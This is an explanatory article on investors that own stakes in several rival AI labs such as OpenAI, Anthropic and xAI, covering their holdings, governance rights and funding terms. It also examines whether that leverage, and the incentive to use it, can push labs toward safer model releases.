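# Investors with stakes in several rival AI labs, and their influence over safety

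## Who owns parts of which AI labs, and why they hold several

A multi-lab investor is a company or fund that owns part of two or more rival frontier labs. A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Frontier labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and has belonged to the rocket company SpaceX since early 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google owns part of Anthropic and, through SpaceX, a small part of xAI. Dozens of investment firms own stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

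Owners can press a company to be careful, for example by asking it to test a model for longer before release, spend more on security, or hold back a product that did badly in testing. An owner with money in several rival labs may have less power to do this at any one of them, or less reason to. Judging either possibility first requires knowing who owns what and why they invested.

### What the labs need, and how investors pay for it

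Frontier models take enormous amounts of computing, and a lab has to commit to much of it years before it knows what the models will earn. Anthropic took in almost $4.6 billion in 2025 and made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to the draft prospectus for its share sale described in Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). By early 2026 it had also made long-term commitments to buy over $417 billion of computing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the version of the prospectus that Anthropic published in October.

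On the same reading, Anthropic depends less on its next funding round than AI labs are usually thought to. It had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Investors' money now backs its future computing much more than it covers current losses.

Anthropic and OpenAI have raised more money than any start-ups before them. Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion from roughly 300 investors, and OpenAI more than $180 billion from roughly 230, according to a New York Times article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger*. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public in 2012, and Uber raised about $20 billion before it did so in 2019.

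Some investments in AI labs are equity, meaning shares in the company. Others are convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may later swap for shares, so a noteholder's eventual stake can be much larger than its present one. The main example is Amazon, which held 14.6% of Anthropic when the shares began trading on November 19, 2026, and would hold 23.6% if it converted all its notes, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon may convert the notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive for the listing, so the unconverted notes remain debt for now.

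In a cloud commitment, the lab promises to buy computing from the investor. That investor is usually a hyperscaler, one of the largest cloud computing companies (here Amazon, Google and Microsoft), which rent out data centers to other businesses. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft and has said it will spend more than $100 billion with Amazon. Critics call these deals circular because the investor's money comes back to it as revenue. DT Next's *Amazon Plans to Invest Up to $25 Billion in Anthropic* briefly describes the pattern.

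### The main cross-holdings

Microsoft has the oldest of the large stakes. When OpenAI reorganized its for-profit arm in October 2025, it put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, counting all of Microsoft's rights as if they had been converted into shares (OpenAI, 2025).

Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk since October, because issuing new shares dilutes any holder who doesn't buy more. In early 2026 OpenAI was on track to raise $120 billion at a valuation of about $850 billion, including the new money. If Microsoft bought none of the new shares, its stake would fall to 27 × (1 − 120/850), or about 23%. Siegler (2026) reaches the same figure in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*. Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gives 27% and $135 billion, according to the Polish site CentrumXP, but these match the October figures, and Microsoft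 seems more likely to have repeated them than to have recalculated its stake. OpenAI was raising money again in November, according to Newcomer's *Latest Fundraising Efforts Show OpenAI & Anthropic on Divergent Paths*, so even 23% may soon be too high.

Microsoft's other stakes are small. In late 2025 it committed $5 billion to Anthropic in a deal in which Nvidia committed $10 billion (Fortune, 2026). In February 2024 it made what it described as a small investment in Mistral, a French lab. The two companies did not disclose the terms, according to Associated Press' *Microsoft just invested in the OpenAI of Europe* (2024).

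Amazon, which invested in OpenAI later than Microsoft, paid $50 billion for about 5% of the company, whereas Microsoft's $13 billion commitment had bought more than a quarter. *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an August 2026 article by 张 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays the Financial Times's account that Amazon had by then paid the whole sum, although OpenAI had met neither of the conditions for the last $35 billion. Amazon had also committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic and paid $18 billion of it.

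Google holds 13.4% of Anthropic in non-voting shares, under a contract that caps its stake at 15%. Press reports often give 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, but those figures come from a filing Anthropic made before it set the final price.

Google acquired its stake in xAI almost by accident. It invested $900 million in SpaceX in 2015, when SpaceX was a rocket company and xAI did not exist. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and went public in June. At the end of that month, Google's parent Alphabet was its largest institutional shareholder, with 551.2 million shares worth about $94 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Alphabet's 2015 SpaceX Bet Now Worth $94 Bn, Tops Institutional Holders List*. Asianet Newsable's *Two Mag-7 Giants Hold Stakes In SPCX As Alphabet Discloses $94B Position* puts the stake at about 6% of SpaceX, but it divides the June value of the shares by a later,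 lower value of the whole company. SpaceX listed at $135 a share and a valuation of $1.7 trillion, which implies some 12.6 billion shares and a stake nearer 4%. Google therefore owns a small part of xAI through a company that does much else. SpaceX also supplies a rival, Anthropic, which agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 to use its supercomputers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

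Nvidia, which sells the chips that most labs train on, promised $30 billion to OpenAI in its early 2026 funding round. When Anthropic went public, Nvidia bought another $10 billion of its stock in a private placement, a direct sale to chosen buyers alongside the public one. Google bought $10 billion of the same placement, according to Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, a Russian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Microsoft and four chip companies shared the remaining $6 billion of the $26 billion placement. There is no official figure for Nvidia's or Microsoft's share of Anthropic, because the company did not have to name holders below 5%, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* explains. The best available figures for those two stakes, and for Nvidia's stake in OpenAI, are Siegler's estimates from March 2026, which he calls imperfect.

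| Investor (its own models) | Lab | Committed | Paid | Share and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (MAI) | OpenAI | $13bn | $11.9bn | about 27%, October 2025; about 23%, March 2026 (estimate) | CentrumXP, OpenAI, Siegler |
| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5bn, plus part of the November 2026 placement | – | about 1.3%, March 2026 (estimate) | Fortune, Siegler |
| Microsoft | Mistral | "small", February 2024 | – | – | Associated Press |
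| Amazon (Nova) | Anthropic | up to $33bn | about $18bn | 14.6%, November 2026 | 张, Lichtenberg |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50bn | $50bn | about 5%, August 2026 | 张 |
| Google (Gemini) | Anthropic | up to $40bn in April 2026, on top of earlier sums | about $33bn, including the placement | 13.4%, November 2026 | Fortune, Lichtenberg |
| Google | xAI, through SpaceX | $0.9bn, 2015 | $0.9bn | about 4% of SpaceX, June 2026 (arithmetic) | Outlook Business |
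| Nvidia (Nemotron) | OpenAI | $30bn, 2026 | – | about 4%, March 2026 (estimate) | Siegler |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | $10bn in 2025, $10bn in November 2026 | – | about 2.6%, March 2026 (estimate, before the placement) | Fortune, Siegler, Sostav |

### The funds that hold both, and the rule they dropped

WIRED, as reported by NDTV, found in June 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic shared about 90 investors, almost 42% of OpenAI's investors and nearly a third of Anthropic's. The New York Times found at least 95 in September. Both counts used data from PitchBook, a database of private investments.

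These counts are a poor guide to how much each investor put in or whether it meant to back both labs. PitchBook includes some buyers who never dealt with either lab and got their shares from employees or earlier investors. Iconiq, a large backer of Anthropic, acquired its stake in OpenAI only because OpenAI bought a company that Iconiq partly owned. SV Angel, which makes small early investments, counts the same as Sequoia Capital, which has put a reported $3 billion into Anthropic and has backed OpenAI since 2021. Certainly fewer than 95 investors deliberately put large sums into both labs, but they include some of the best-known investment firms, among them Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter.

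Venture capital firms, which buy into young companies, used to avoid backing rivals. A firm would pick one company in a new field, take a large stake and a board seat, and help to run it. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when Facebook went public, Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and each had a partner on the company's board. A director hears a company's plans and owes it loyalty, so the same person cannot easily serve on a competitor's board. Founders also feared that a shared backer would leak their secrets or favor the other company if forced to choose.

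OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to preserve some of the old rule against backing rivals. *With AI, investor loyalty is (almost) dead*, published on poweredbyai.app, recounts that in 2024 he reportedly gave investors a list of rivals he did not want them to back, including Anthropic and xAI. He later denied threatening to shut anyone out of future rounds, but said that investors who took more than a passive stake in a rival would stop receiving OpenAI's confidential information. Around 2023, when the talent manager Guy Oseary wanted his firm, Sound Ventures, to back Anthropic as well as OpenAI, the firm still asked both companies' chief executives for permission.

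*Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, collects the reasons investors were giving by February 2026 for backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. Some argued that the two labs hardly competed, since ChatGPT was for consumers and Claude for programmers, though this argument was weakening as each company moved into the other's market. Others promised to keep separate partners on each investment, with an "invisible wall" between them. Altimeter's founder held that great companies win or lose on their own merits, whoever else their investors back.

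Some large funds still choose one lab. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, both early backers of OpenAI, have declined to invest in Anthropic, and Thrive's founder called his firm "serial monogamists". Khosla has nonetheless backed at least four AI coding start-ups, which it regards as being in different markets. A fund that chooses one lab gives up a share of the other's gains, but some firms judge their relationship with the lab they back to be worth that.

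The old norm also depended on investors holding large stakes, which few funds can now afford. Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and Iconiq are among Anthropic's better-known backers, with stakes as small as 1%, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), another summary of the Times article. Some venture investors still sit on boards, as Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital does at Anthropic. But a fund with 1% and no board seat has less inside information that it could pass to a rival, and the lab has less reason to demand that it not back competitors.

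### Why investors spread their money

Investors most often back several labs because nobody knows which will win. Mascarenhas, in *More VC Firms Are Investing in AI Rivals*, compares the practice to buying an index fund. Suppose a fund has $10 billion to invest in two labs. One will multiply its investors' money by ten, the other will lose it all, and each is equally likely to be the winner. If the fund puts everything into one lab, it ends with either $100 billion or nothing. If it splits the money equally, it is certain to end with $50 billion, which is also the average result of betting on one lab. In reality, both labs may thrive or both may fail, but the appeal to someone managing other people's savings is obvious. Karan Mehandru of the venture firm Madrona told the Times that few large funds want to admit they "missed both".

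The technology companies also need to insure against their own models turning out poorly. Siegler calls their stakes hedges on in-house AI work and a response to the stakes their competitors hold.

Some investors also fund labs to gain customers. Amazon wants both labs to use Trainium, the chip it designed as an alternative to Nvidia's, and according to the Financial Times account this was a large part of its reason for backing them. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, about twice what Microsoft had by then paid into OpenAI in total. In the following quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft's profit from these sales is smaller, because it has to build and power data centers to serve OpenAI. Still, sales on this scale give a supplier a reason to fund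 several labs, even if it knew which one would win.

The third reason companies give is that customers want a choice of models. Axios' *Microsoft shifts AI focus off Sam Altman* reports that in early 2024 Microsoft announced it would seek a "broad array of AI partnerships" beyond OpenAI, and that its cloud then offered about 1,600 models. Axios also read this as a message to antitrust regulators, since the OpenAI stake would look smaller as one partnership among many. Reselling models is a substantial business. Sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and in 2025 the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar.

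However, this reason explains partnerships better than ownership. A cloud company can resell a model without owning shares in its maker, and Mistral was arranging to work with Amazon and Google when Microsoft invested in it. Buying equity also gives the investor a share in the lab's growth and gives the lab money to pay for more computing.

### Power and incentive

None of these reasons concerns safety. How investing in several labs affects safety depends on two things. The first is leverage, meaning whether an investor can change what a lab does by giving or withholding something the lab wants. The size of a stake is a poor guide to leverage. Amazon's 14.6% stake in Anthropic carries no vote, but Anthropic could hardly do without the computing it rents from Amazon.

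The second is incentive, meaning whether the investor would gain by using whatever leverage it has. The fund in the example above split its $10 billion between two labs, so it no longer cares which of them comes out ahead. It might therefore accept a safety delay that made one of them lose the race, or it might accept carelessness that had the same result. A small shareholder with all its money in one lab could have every reason to worry about an accident there but no way to prevent one. A hyperscaler with stakes in two labs and computing contracts with both could have the means to prevent an accident but little reason to use them. A second stake can also push leverage and incentive in opposite directions, if it gives the investor somewhere else to take its money and also changes what it stands to lose.

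## What an investor can make a lab do

An investor has leverage over a lab if the lab would lose something by refusing its request. Suppose an investor asks a lab to delay a model for two months of extra testing, and the delay would cost the lab $2 billion. The investor threatens to hold back money that the lab could replace only at an extra cost of $5 billion. If the lab sees a 30% chance that the investor means it, refusing has an expected cost of 0.3 × $5 billion, or $1.5 billion, and the lab releases the model on time. If it sees a 50% chance, refusing costs $2.5 billion on average, and the lab waits. In general, a threat works when

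p × L > C

where C is the cost of doing what the investor asks, L is the loss the investor can inflict, and p is the lab's estimate of the chance that the investor will go through with it.

L depends partly on what alternatives the lab has to the investor. Both L and p also depend on the investor's legal rights, since an investor can't credibly threaten to withhold something a court would make it provide. A few rights let an investor act without making a threat.

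### Votes, board seats and vetoes

Shareholders' votes matter mainly because they elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. An investor with enough votes could replace directors who had approved a careless release. An investor with fewer votes could still propose a resolution asking the lab to publish its test results before each launch, which could embarrass the managers if many other shareholders supported it.

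A board seat gives an investor's representative a say before the lab makes a decision. A director could ask for a model's test results and vote against releasing the model. A board observer can attend meetings, read the board papers and warn the directors, but has no vote.

Consent rights are vetoes over particular decisions. Investors usually negotiate them to protect their money, for example by blocking a sale of the company at a low price. A safety version would require the investor's consent before the lab could weaken its safety policy or release a model that had failed a named test. This would be a very strong power, because the investor could block these decisions without holding a majority or making threats.

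Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder, has no votes, board seat or board observer at the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder*.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. Delaware law, for instance, gives a class of stock a vote on charter changes that would specifically harm that class. Class N holders could therefore vote against a charter change that would take away their share of the profits, but they have no vote on who runs the company.

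Anthropic's Class F stock is a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, held by a company that its seven co-founders formed. Four of the seven can decide any ordinary question, and each may sell or give away 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their say, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* lists the founders' holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or roughly 13% of the company. If all seven founders sold 98% of these shares, they would own about 0.25% of Anthropic and still hold most of the general votes. Their control share (their share of power over the company's decisions) would be far larger than their cash-flow share (their share of its profits). Amazon, by contrast, has a cash-flow share of 14.6%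 and almost no control share.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not a general vote, elects and removes the Class T directors, who make up a majority of Anthropic's board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could appoint directors who would. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good governance in general than one for AI safety.

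Votes would not have given the cloud companies much control over Anthropic. The founders' special share leaves 49.9% of the general votes for all other shares. If every Class N share became a Class A share, Amazon would have 14.6% of that remainder, or about 7.3% of the general votes, and Google would have about 6.7%. Those votes elect only a minority of the board. With or without votes, an investor who wants Anthropic to be more careful has to persuade the founders or the trustees.

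A shareholder without a vote can still sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. Delaware law lets shareholders sue to enforce this duty if they hold 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth if the company is listed. Amazon or Google could in principle sue Anthropic for putting sales ahead of safety.

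Investors who sued a lab's directors over the release of a model would probably lose. Directors satisfy their duty if they make an informed, disinterested decision that a person of sound judgment could approve, and most decisions to release a model would meet that standard. Amazon would also be suing a customer that has promised it $110 billion.

### OpenAI's Foundation, Microsoft and Amazon

One shareholder, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, OpenAI Group. It kept this right in the reorganization of October 2025, when it received about 26% of the shares. Its control comes from special rights that Microsoft, which has a slightly larger stake, does not have. A committee of the Foundation oversees safety and can stop a model's release.

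OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that, on questions of safety and security, its directors would consider only the company's mission and not shareholders' returns. An investor could appeal to that promise when asking OpenAI to delay a risky model, but the promise would weaken the case of an investor who wanted the model released early to protect its returns.

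Microsoft has no seat on OpenAI's board. It gained a non-voting observer after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023 with almost no warning to Microsoft. It gave up that position in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. Its remaining rights come from contracts.

Under the terms that OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models. The exclusivity would last until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people can. In practice, OpenAI needs Microsoft's consent to sell its API products on another cloud. This gives Microsoft a say in where OpenAI sells a model, but not in whether the model is safe to sell.

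The announced terms that concern safety mostly restrict Microsoft. Microsoft may use OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before OpenAI has declared it, Microsoft must keep within limits on the computing involved. An independent panel must check any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. The panel's verdict determines how long Microsoft keeps its research rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but the panel has no announced power to hold back a dangerous model.

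In the same agreement, OpenAI ordered $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, which left it with less control over who else supplies OpenAI. When Amazon made a deal with OpenAI in early 2026, Microsoft still had exclusive access to OpenAI's intellectual property and a share of OpenAI's revenue from other clouds, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.

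Amazon's rights at OpenAI are less clear. In its *Equity Commitment* (2026), a letter promising OpenAI $35 billion, Amazon agreed to buy Series C preferred stock. The letter also mentions a separate "Series C-NV". If NV stands for non-voting, Amazon's own shares presumably have votes, but 5% of the votes gives it little influence when the Foundation appoints every director. Any rights to information or consultation would normally be in the investors' rights agreement and the separate investment letter that the commitment letter mentions, but Amazon filed neither with the commitment letter.

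### What investors can see

An investor can't object to a release if it doesn't know that the model failed a test. Information rights usually cover accounts and budgets. Information rights that covered safety would entitle the investor to test results and incident reports, or let it send in outside testers.

Microsoft comes closest to having independent access to a lab's models, through its rights at OpenAI. Those rights cover the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and runs on. Until 2030, or until a panel verifies AGI if that happens first, they also cover OpenAI's confidential research methods and models meant only for internal use. Microsoft's engineers could therefore examine some models without relying on OpenAI's description of them. If they found something alarming, Microsoft would still have to persuade OpenAI's board to act.

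The cloud companies also know a lot about Anthropic, though most of it would not help them judge safety. Anthropic warns that they can see its prices and commercial terms, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It also warns that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete, as Lichtenberg reports. This gives Anthropic a reason to keep technical details from them. Sharing safety tests is awkward because a test for dangerous abilities can also show a competitor what an unreleased model can do.

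### Money paid in stages

Staged funding seems well suited to safety conditions. An investor promises a large sum, pays part of it, and releases the rest when the lab has met the agreed conditions. For example, the investor could release $5 billion once outside testers had examined a new model, or once the lab had fixed known weaknesses in its security.

The conditions that investors are known to have set concern matters other than safety. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic $30 billion subject to performance milestones that neither company explained, according to ITPro's *Google once again ramps up funding for Anthropic*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed in October allow Google to tie this money to revenue targets. The main staged commitments compare as follows.

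| Funding | What releases it | What the companies redacted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic, $30bn | revenue targets, if Google requires them | the targets | Rijo |
| Amazon to Anthropic, $15bn | computing-capacity milestones, $5bn at a time | the units of capacity | NDTV Profit, Rijo |
| Broadcom to Anthropic, $42bn in notes | rent falling due on leased chips | chip prices | Rijo |
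| Amazon to OpenAI, $35bn | Amazon's choice; compulsory after certain milestones or a US listing | the milestones and several other conditions | Amazon |

Revenue targets can work against safety. Suppose Google would release $10 billion if Anthropic's sales reached a certain level by December, and two months of extra testing would make Anthropic miss it. The testing would cost Anthropic the delayed payment on top of the lost sales. In the formula above, Google's condition would raise C, the cost of being careful. Google could support caution at little expense by waiving the target for a lab that had delayed a model for a good reason.

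An investor also loses this kind of leverage as it hands over its money. By October, Google could buy only another $20 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, and its $10 billion purchase at the listing was due to reduce that by up to $10 billion, according to NDTV Profit. Anthropic had $131 billion in hand before it listed, so it could do without the remaining $10 billion or so.

Broadcom, a chip company, found a way to penalize bad conduct after lending the money. Its notes, which are used to pay the rent on Anthropic's chips, charge 9% interest, or 13% if Broadcom issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". A lender could do the same for safety by raising the rate if the lab failed an outside audit. Some companies already borrow at rates that depend on whether they meet environmental targets.

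Amazon could delay buying $35 billion of OpenAI stock, but it could not refuse once agreed conditions were met. According to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), it could buy any part of the stock whenever it chose, and had to buy the rest once OpenAI met certain milestones or listed its shares in the United States. The commitment would lapse at the end of 2028.

*Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (Drecksler, 2026) reports that Amazon paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and the other $21.3 billion by early August. OpenAI had not gone public, and according to the Financial Times it had not met the other condition either, though Amazon's filing does not make clear which milestones, if any, released the money.

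If the Financial Times is right, Amazon gave up its leverage over the last $35 billion up to two years before it had to. The letter fixed the share price in advance, so Amazon wouldn't have paid more per share by waiting. It may have wanted OpenAI to have the money sooner, since OpenAI would spend some of it on Amazon's cloud.

Suppose that in May 2026 Amazon had instead offered to pay early only if OpenAI delayed a model. OpenAI could not have forced Amazon to pay before a milestone or a listing, so a threat to withhold the money until then would have been credible. But by refusing, OpenAI would have lost only the benefit of getting the money early, which makes L much smaller than $35 billion. The threat would have had almost no force once OpenAI gave notice that it had met the milestones, because Amazon would then have had five business days to pay, and the letter allowed OpenAI to ask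 a court to enforce payment.

The visible text of the letter sets no safety condition on Amazon's payment. Before Amazon has to pay, OpenAI must have kept its contractual promises, and its chief executive or finance chief must certify this. OpenAI must also not be bankrupt or have agreed to sell itself. Amazon's commitment ends if the two companies' collaboration agreement ends. A serious accident might put OpenAI in breach of a promise to its investors, but Amazon could refuse to pay on that ground only after the harm had happened.

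The passages Amazon redacted could still contain a safety condition. They include the milestones, two commercial conditions and the definition of a "Specified Event". Such an event can begin and end, and Amazon apparently does not have to pay while it lasts. OpenAI must report it within two business days of its senior managers learning of it. A major security breach would fit this description, but so would a lawsuit or a government investigation. The letter deals with Specified Events alongside regulatory approvals, so legal trouble seems more likely.

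US securities rules let companies black out terms that are confidential and not material. The blacked-out terms can still be important, since Amazon treated the milestones that decided when $35 billion fell due as such terms.

### Computing power and sales

A company that controls a lab's computing could in principle stop it from training or running a model. For example, Google might offer Anthropic more chips in 2028 on the condition that outsiders test any model Anthropic trains on those chips.

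The contracts already in force leave less room for such demands. Anthropic can cancel its $110 billion commitment to Amazon only if Amazon commits a material breach, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. This condition makes threats risky for Amazon. If Amazon cut off promised computing to force a safety measure, it would probably be in breach, unless the contract let it suspend service on such grounds. Anthropic could then cancel the whole commitment.

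Suppliers have more leverage over computing they have not yet promised. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on Google-designed chips, from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031, according to Hindustan Times. It complains that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and won't supply all the capacity it needs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report. Reuters reports that Anthropic warns investors that its reliance on a few partners could hurt its access to computing. The complaint is about competition, but a supplier that can hold back capacity for commercial reasons could also do so for safety reasons.

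Cloud companies can also decide which models to sell in their marketplaces, which bring in a large part of Anthropic's revenue. If its contract allowed, a cloud company that distrusted a new version of Claude could refuse to sell it and keep selling older ones. This would hurt Anthropic less than losing its chips, because customers could still buy the new version from Anthropic directly, but it would target the model that caused the concern.

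### What regulators found

Competition authorities have examined how much influence these partnerships give the investor, though not out of concern for safety. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can treat a partnership as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other's commercial policy. This is the lowest of the three levels of control in UK merger law.

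The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in May 2024 that Microsoft had not gained material influence over Mistral, and in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. It closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic in September 2024 without deciding whether Amazon had gained such influence, because Anthropic's UK sales and the two companies' combined share of the UK market were too small for a merger review.

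In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control of it. The CMA reached the second conclusion partly because OpenAI had come to depend less on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main funder and, for years, its exclusive cloud supplier, so the finding fits the idea that supplying a lab can give a company as much influence as holding votes in it.

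These decisions are now somewhat out of date. The CMA cleared Google's partnership with Anthropic before Google made its much larger commitments of 2026, and Microsoft has since lost its right of first refusal at OpenAI. Influence over commercial policy is also broader than influence over safety. An investor might affect a lab's prices or its choice of chips without being able to delay a model.

US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff used the agency's power to demand confidential documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), found that the cloud companies had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, some rights of control, and exclusivity. The labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services,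 and the investors gained access to sensitive technical and business information.

The FTC staff found that an investor without votes may still have a contractual right to be consulted before the lab makes certain decisions, so share classes can understate an investor's influence. The lab still makes the final decision. Because the staff were studying effects on competition, they did not ask whether anyone had used these rights to raise safety concerns. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as FTC chair, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about, according to Lichtenberg.

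### Why the partners have no votes

Amazon's Anthropic shares have no vote, and they would still have none if Amazon sold all its OpenAI stock. Its lack of votes is therefore not evidence that hedging across rival labs makes investors powerless. Hedging can weaken only the leverage an investor has, such as control over computing capacity it has not yet promised.

Hedging could still indirectly explain why some investors lack votes, if Anthropic refused them votes because they also backed its rivals. By April 2026, Amazon's stake in Anthropic consisted entirely of convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock, according to Fortune. Hedging is unlikely to be the reason, because Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023 and did not invest in OpenAI until 2026.

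Anthropic's share classes also restrict voting based on who holds the stock, and owning part of a rival lab does not by itself trigger the restriction. Anyone can buy Class A stock and vote it, including a fund that owns part of OpenAI. Class N stock has no vote, but when a partner sells it to an unrelated buyer, it generally turns into Class A and gains one.

A more plausible explanation is that the partners are also Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that this creates conflicts of interest. On the cover of its registration statement, Anthropic describes the holders of Class N stock as mainly strategic business partners, but gives no reason for denying them votes. Rijo reports, however, that Anthropic employees who leave for a competitor lose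 their special voting stock.

Investors may also have preferred not to have votes. US law requires companies to notify the government before completing large purchases of voting shares, and generally exempts non-voting ones. Non-voting stock has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. This gives investors an incentive to forgo votes, though Newsquawk offers no evidence that Amazon had it in mind. Lichtenberg compares the arrangement with Microsoft's 1997 investment in Apple, a competitor, which was also in non-voting stock.

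Rivalry and merger law are probably both part of why the partners got no votes. The two are hard to separate because regulators worry most about an investor's votes when the investor competes with the company. The founders' wish to stay in charge explains only why nobody else got a majority.

There is better evidence that an investor can lose access to information by taking a stake in a rival lab, since Altman warned OpenAI's investors of this in 2024. Such an investor would keep its shares and any votes attached to them, but would know less about the models it might want to raise concerns about.

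## How alternatives change bargaining power on both sides

An investor that can fund another lab loses less by refusing a deal, as does a lab that can raise money elsewhere. Each side's outside option is what it would have without the deal, and the spread of multi-lab investing has improved that option for both.

An investor's threat to withhold money is stronger when it can easily fund a rival lab, and weaker when the lab can find other investors. The lab in the earlier example would lose $2 billion by delaying a model and $5 billion if an investor withheld its money. It released the model on time when it saw a 30% chance that the investor meant the threat. If the investor could easily move the money to a rival, the lab might raise that estimate to 50%, which was enough to make it wait. But if other investors would replace most of the money, so that losing this one would cost the lab only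 $3 billion, the expected loss from refusing would be 0.5 × $3 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion loss from delay, so the lab would release the model on time.

### How two sides split a deal

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two sides would divide the gains from a deal. Each side first gets the value of its outside option, and the two then share equally whatever the deal adds. If the deal is worth V in total, the investor's outside option is worth a, and the lab's is worth b, the investor gets

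a + (V − a − b)/2 = (V + a − b)/2

and the lab gets (V + b − a)/2. The equal split assumes that neither side is more patient or better at negotiating. Under this rule, only the difference between the two outside options affects who gets more.

Suppose a cloud company and a lab could create $10 billion of value by working together. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Who has good alternatives | Investor's outside option | Lab's outside option | Investor gets | Lab gets |
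|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the investor | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Both, but the lab's are better | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Both, but the investor's are better | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

When the investor's outside option rises from $1 billion to $3 billion and the lab's rises from $1 billion to $5 billion, the investor ends up $1 billion worse off because the lab's outside option improved by more.

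The investor could take part of its share as a safety measure instead of money. For example, if extra testing would cost the lab $1 billion, the investor could accept $1 billion less in return for it. The investor would have to want the extra safety, and its bargaining power limits how much it could buy this way.

An investor's bargaining power with a lab depends more on its freedom to invest in a rival than on any stake it already owns in one. Amazon's existing Anthropic shares give it little leverage in talks with OpenAI unless it could also put new money into Anthropic. A fund that owns only OpenAI stock but could join Anthropic's next funding round has almost as good an outside option as a fund that owns both.

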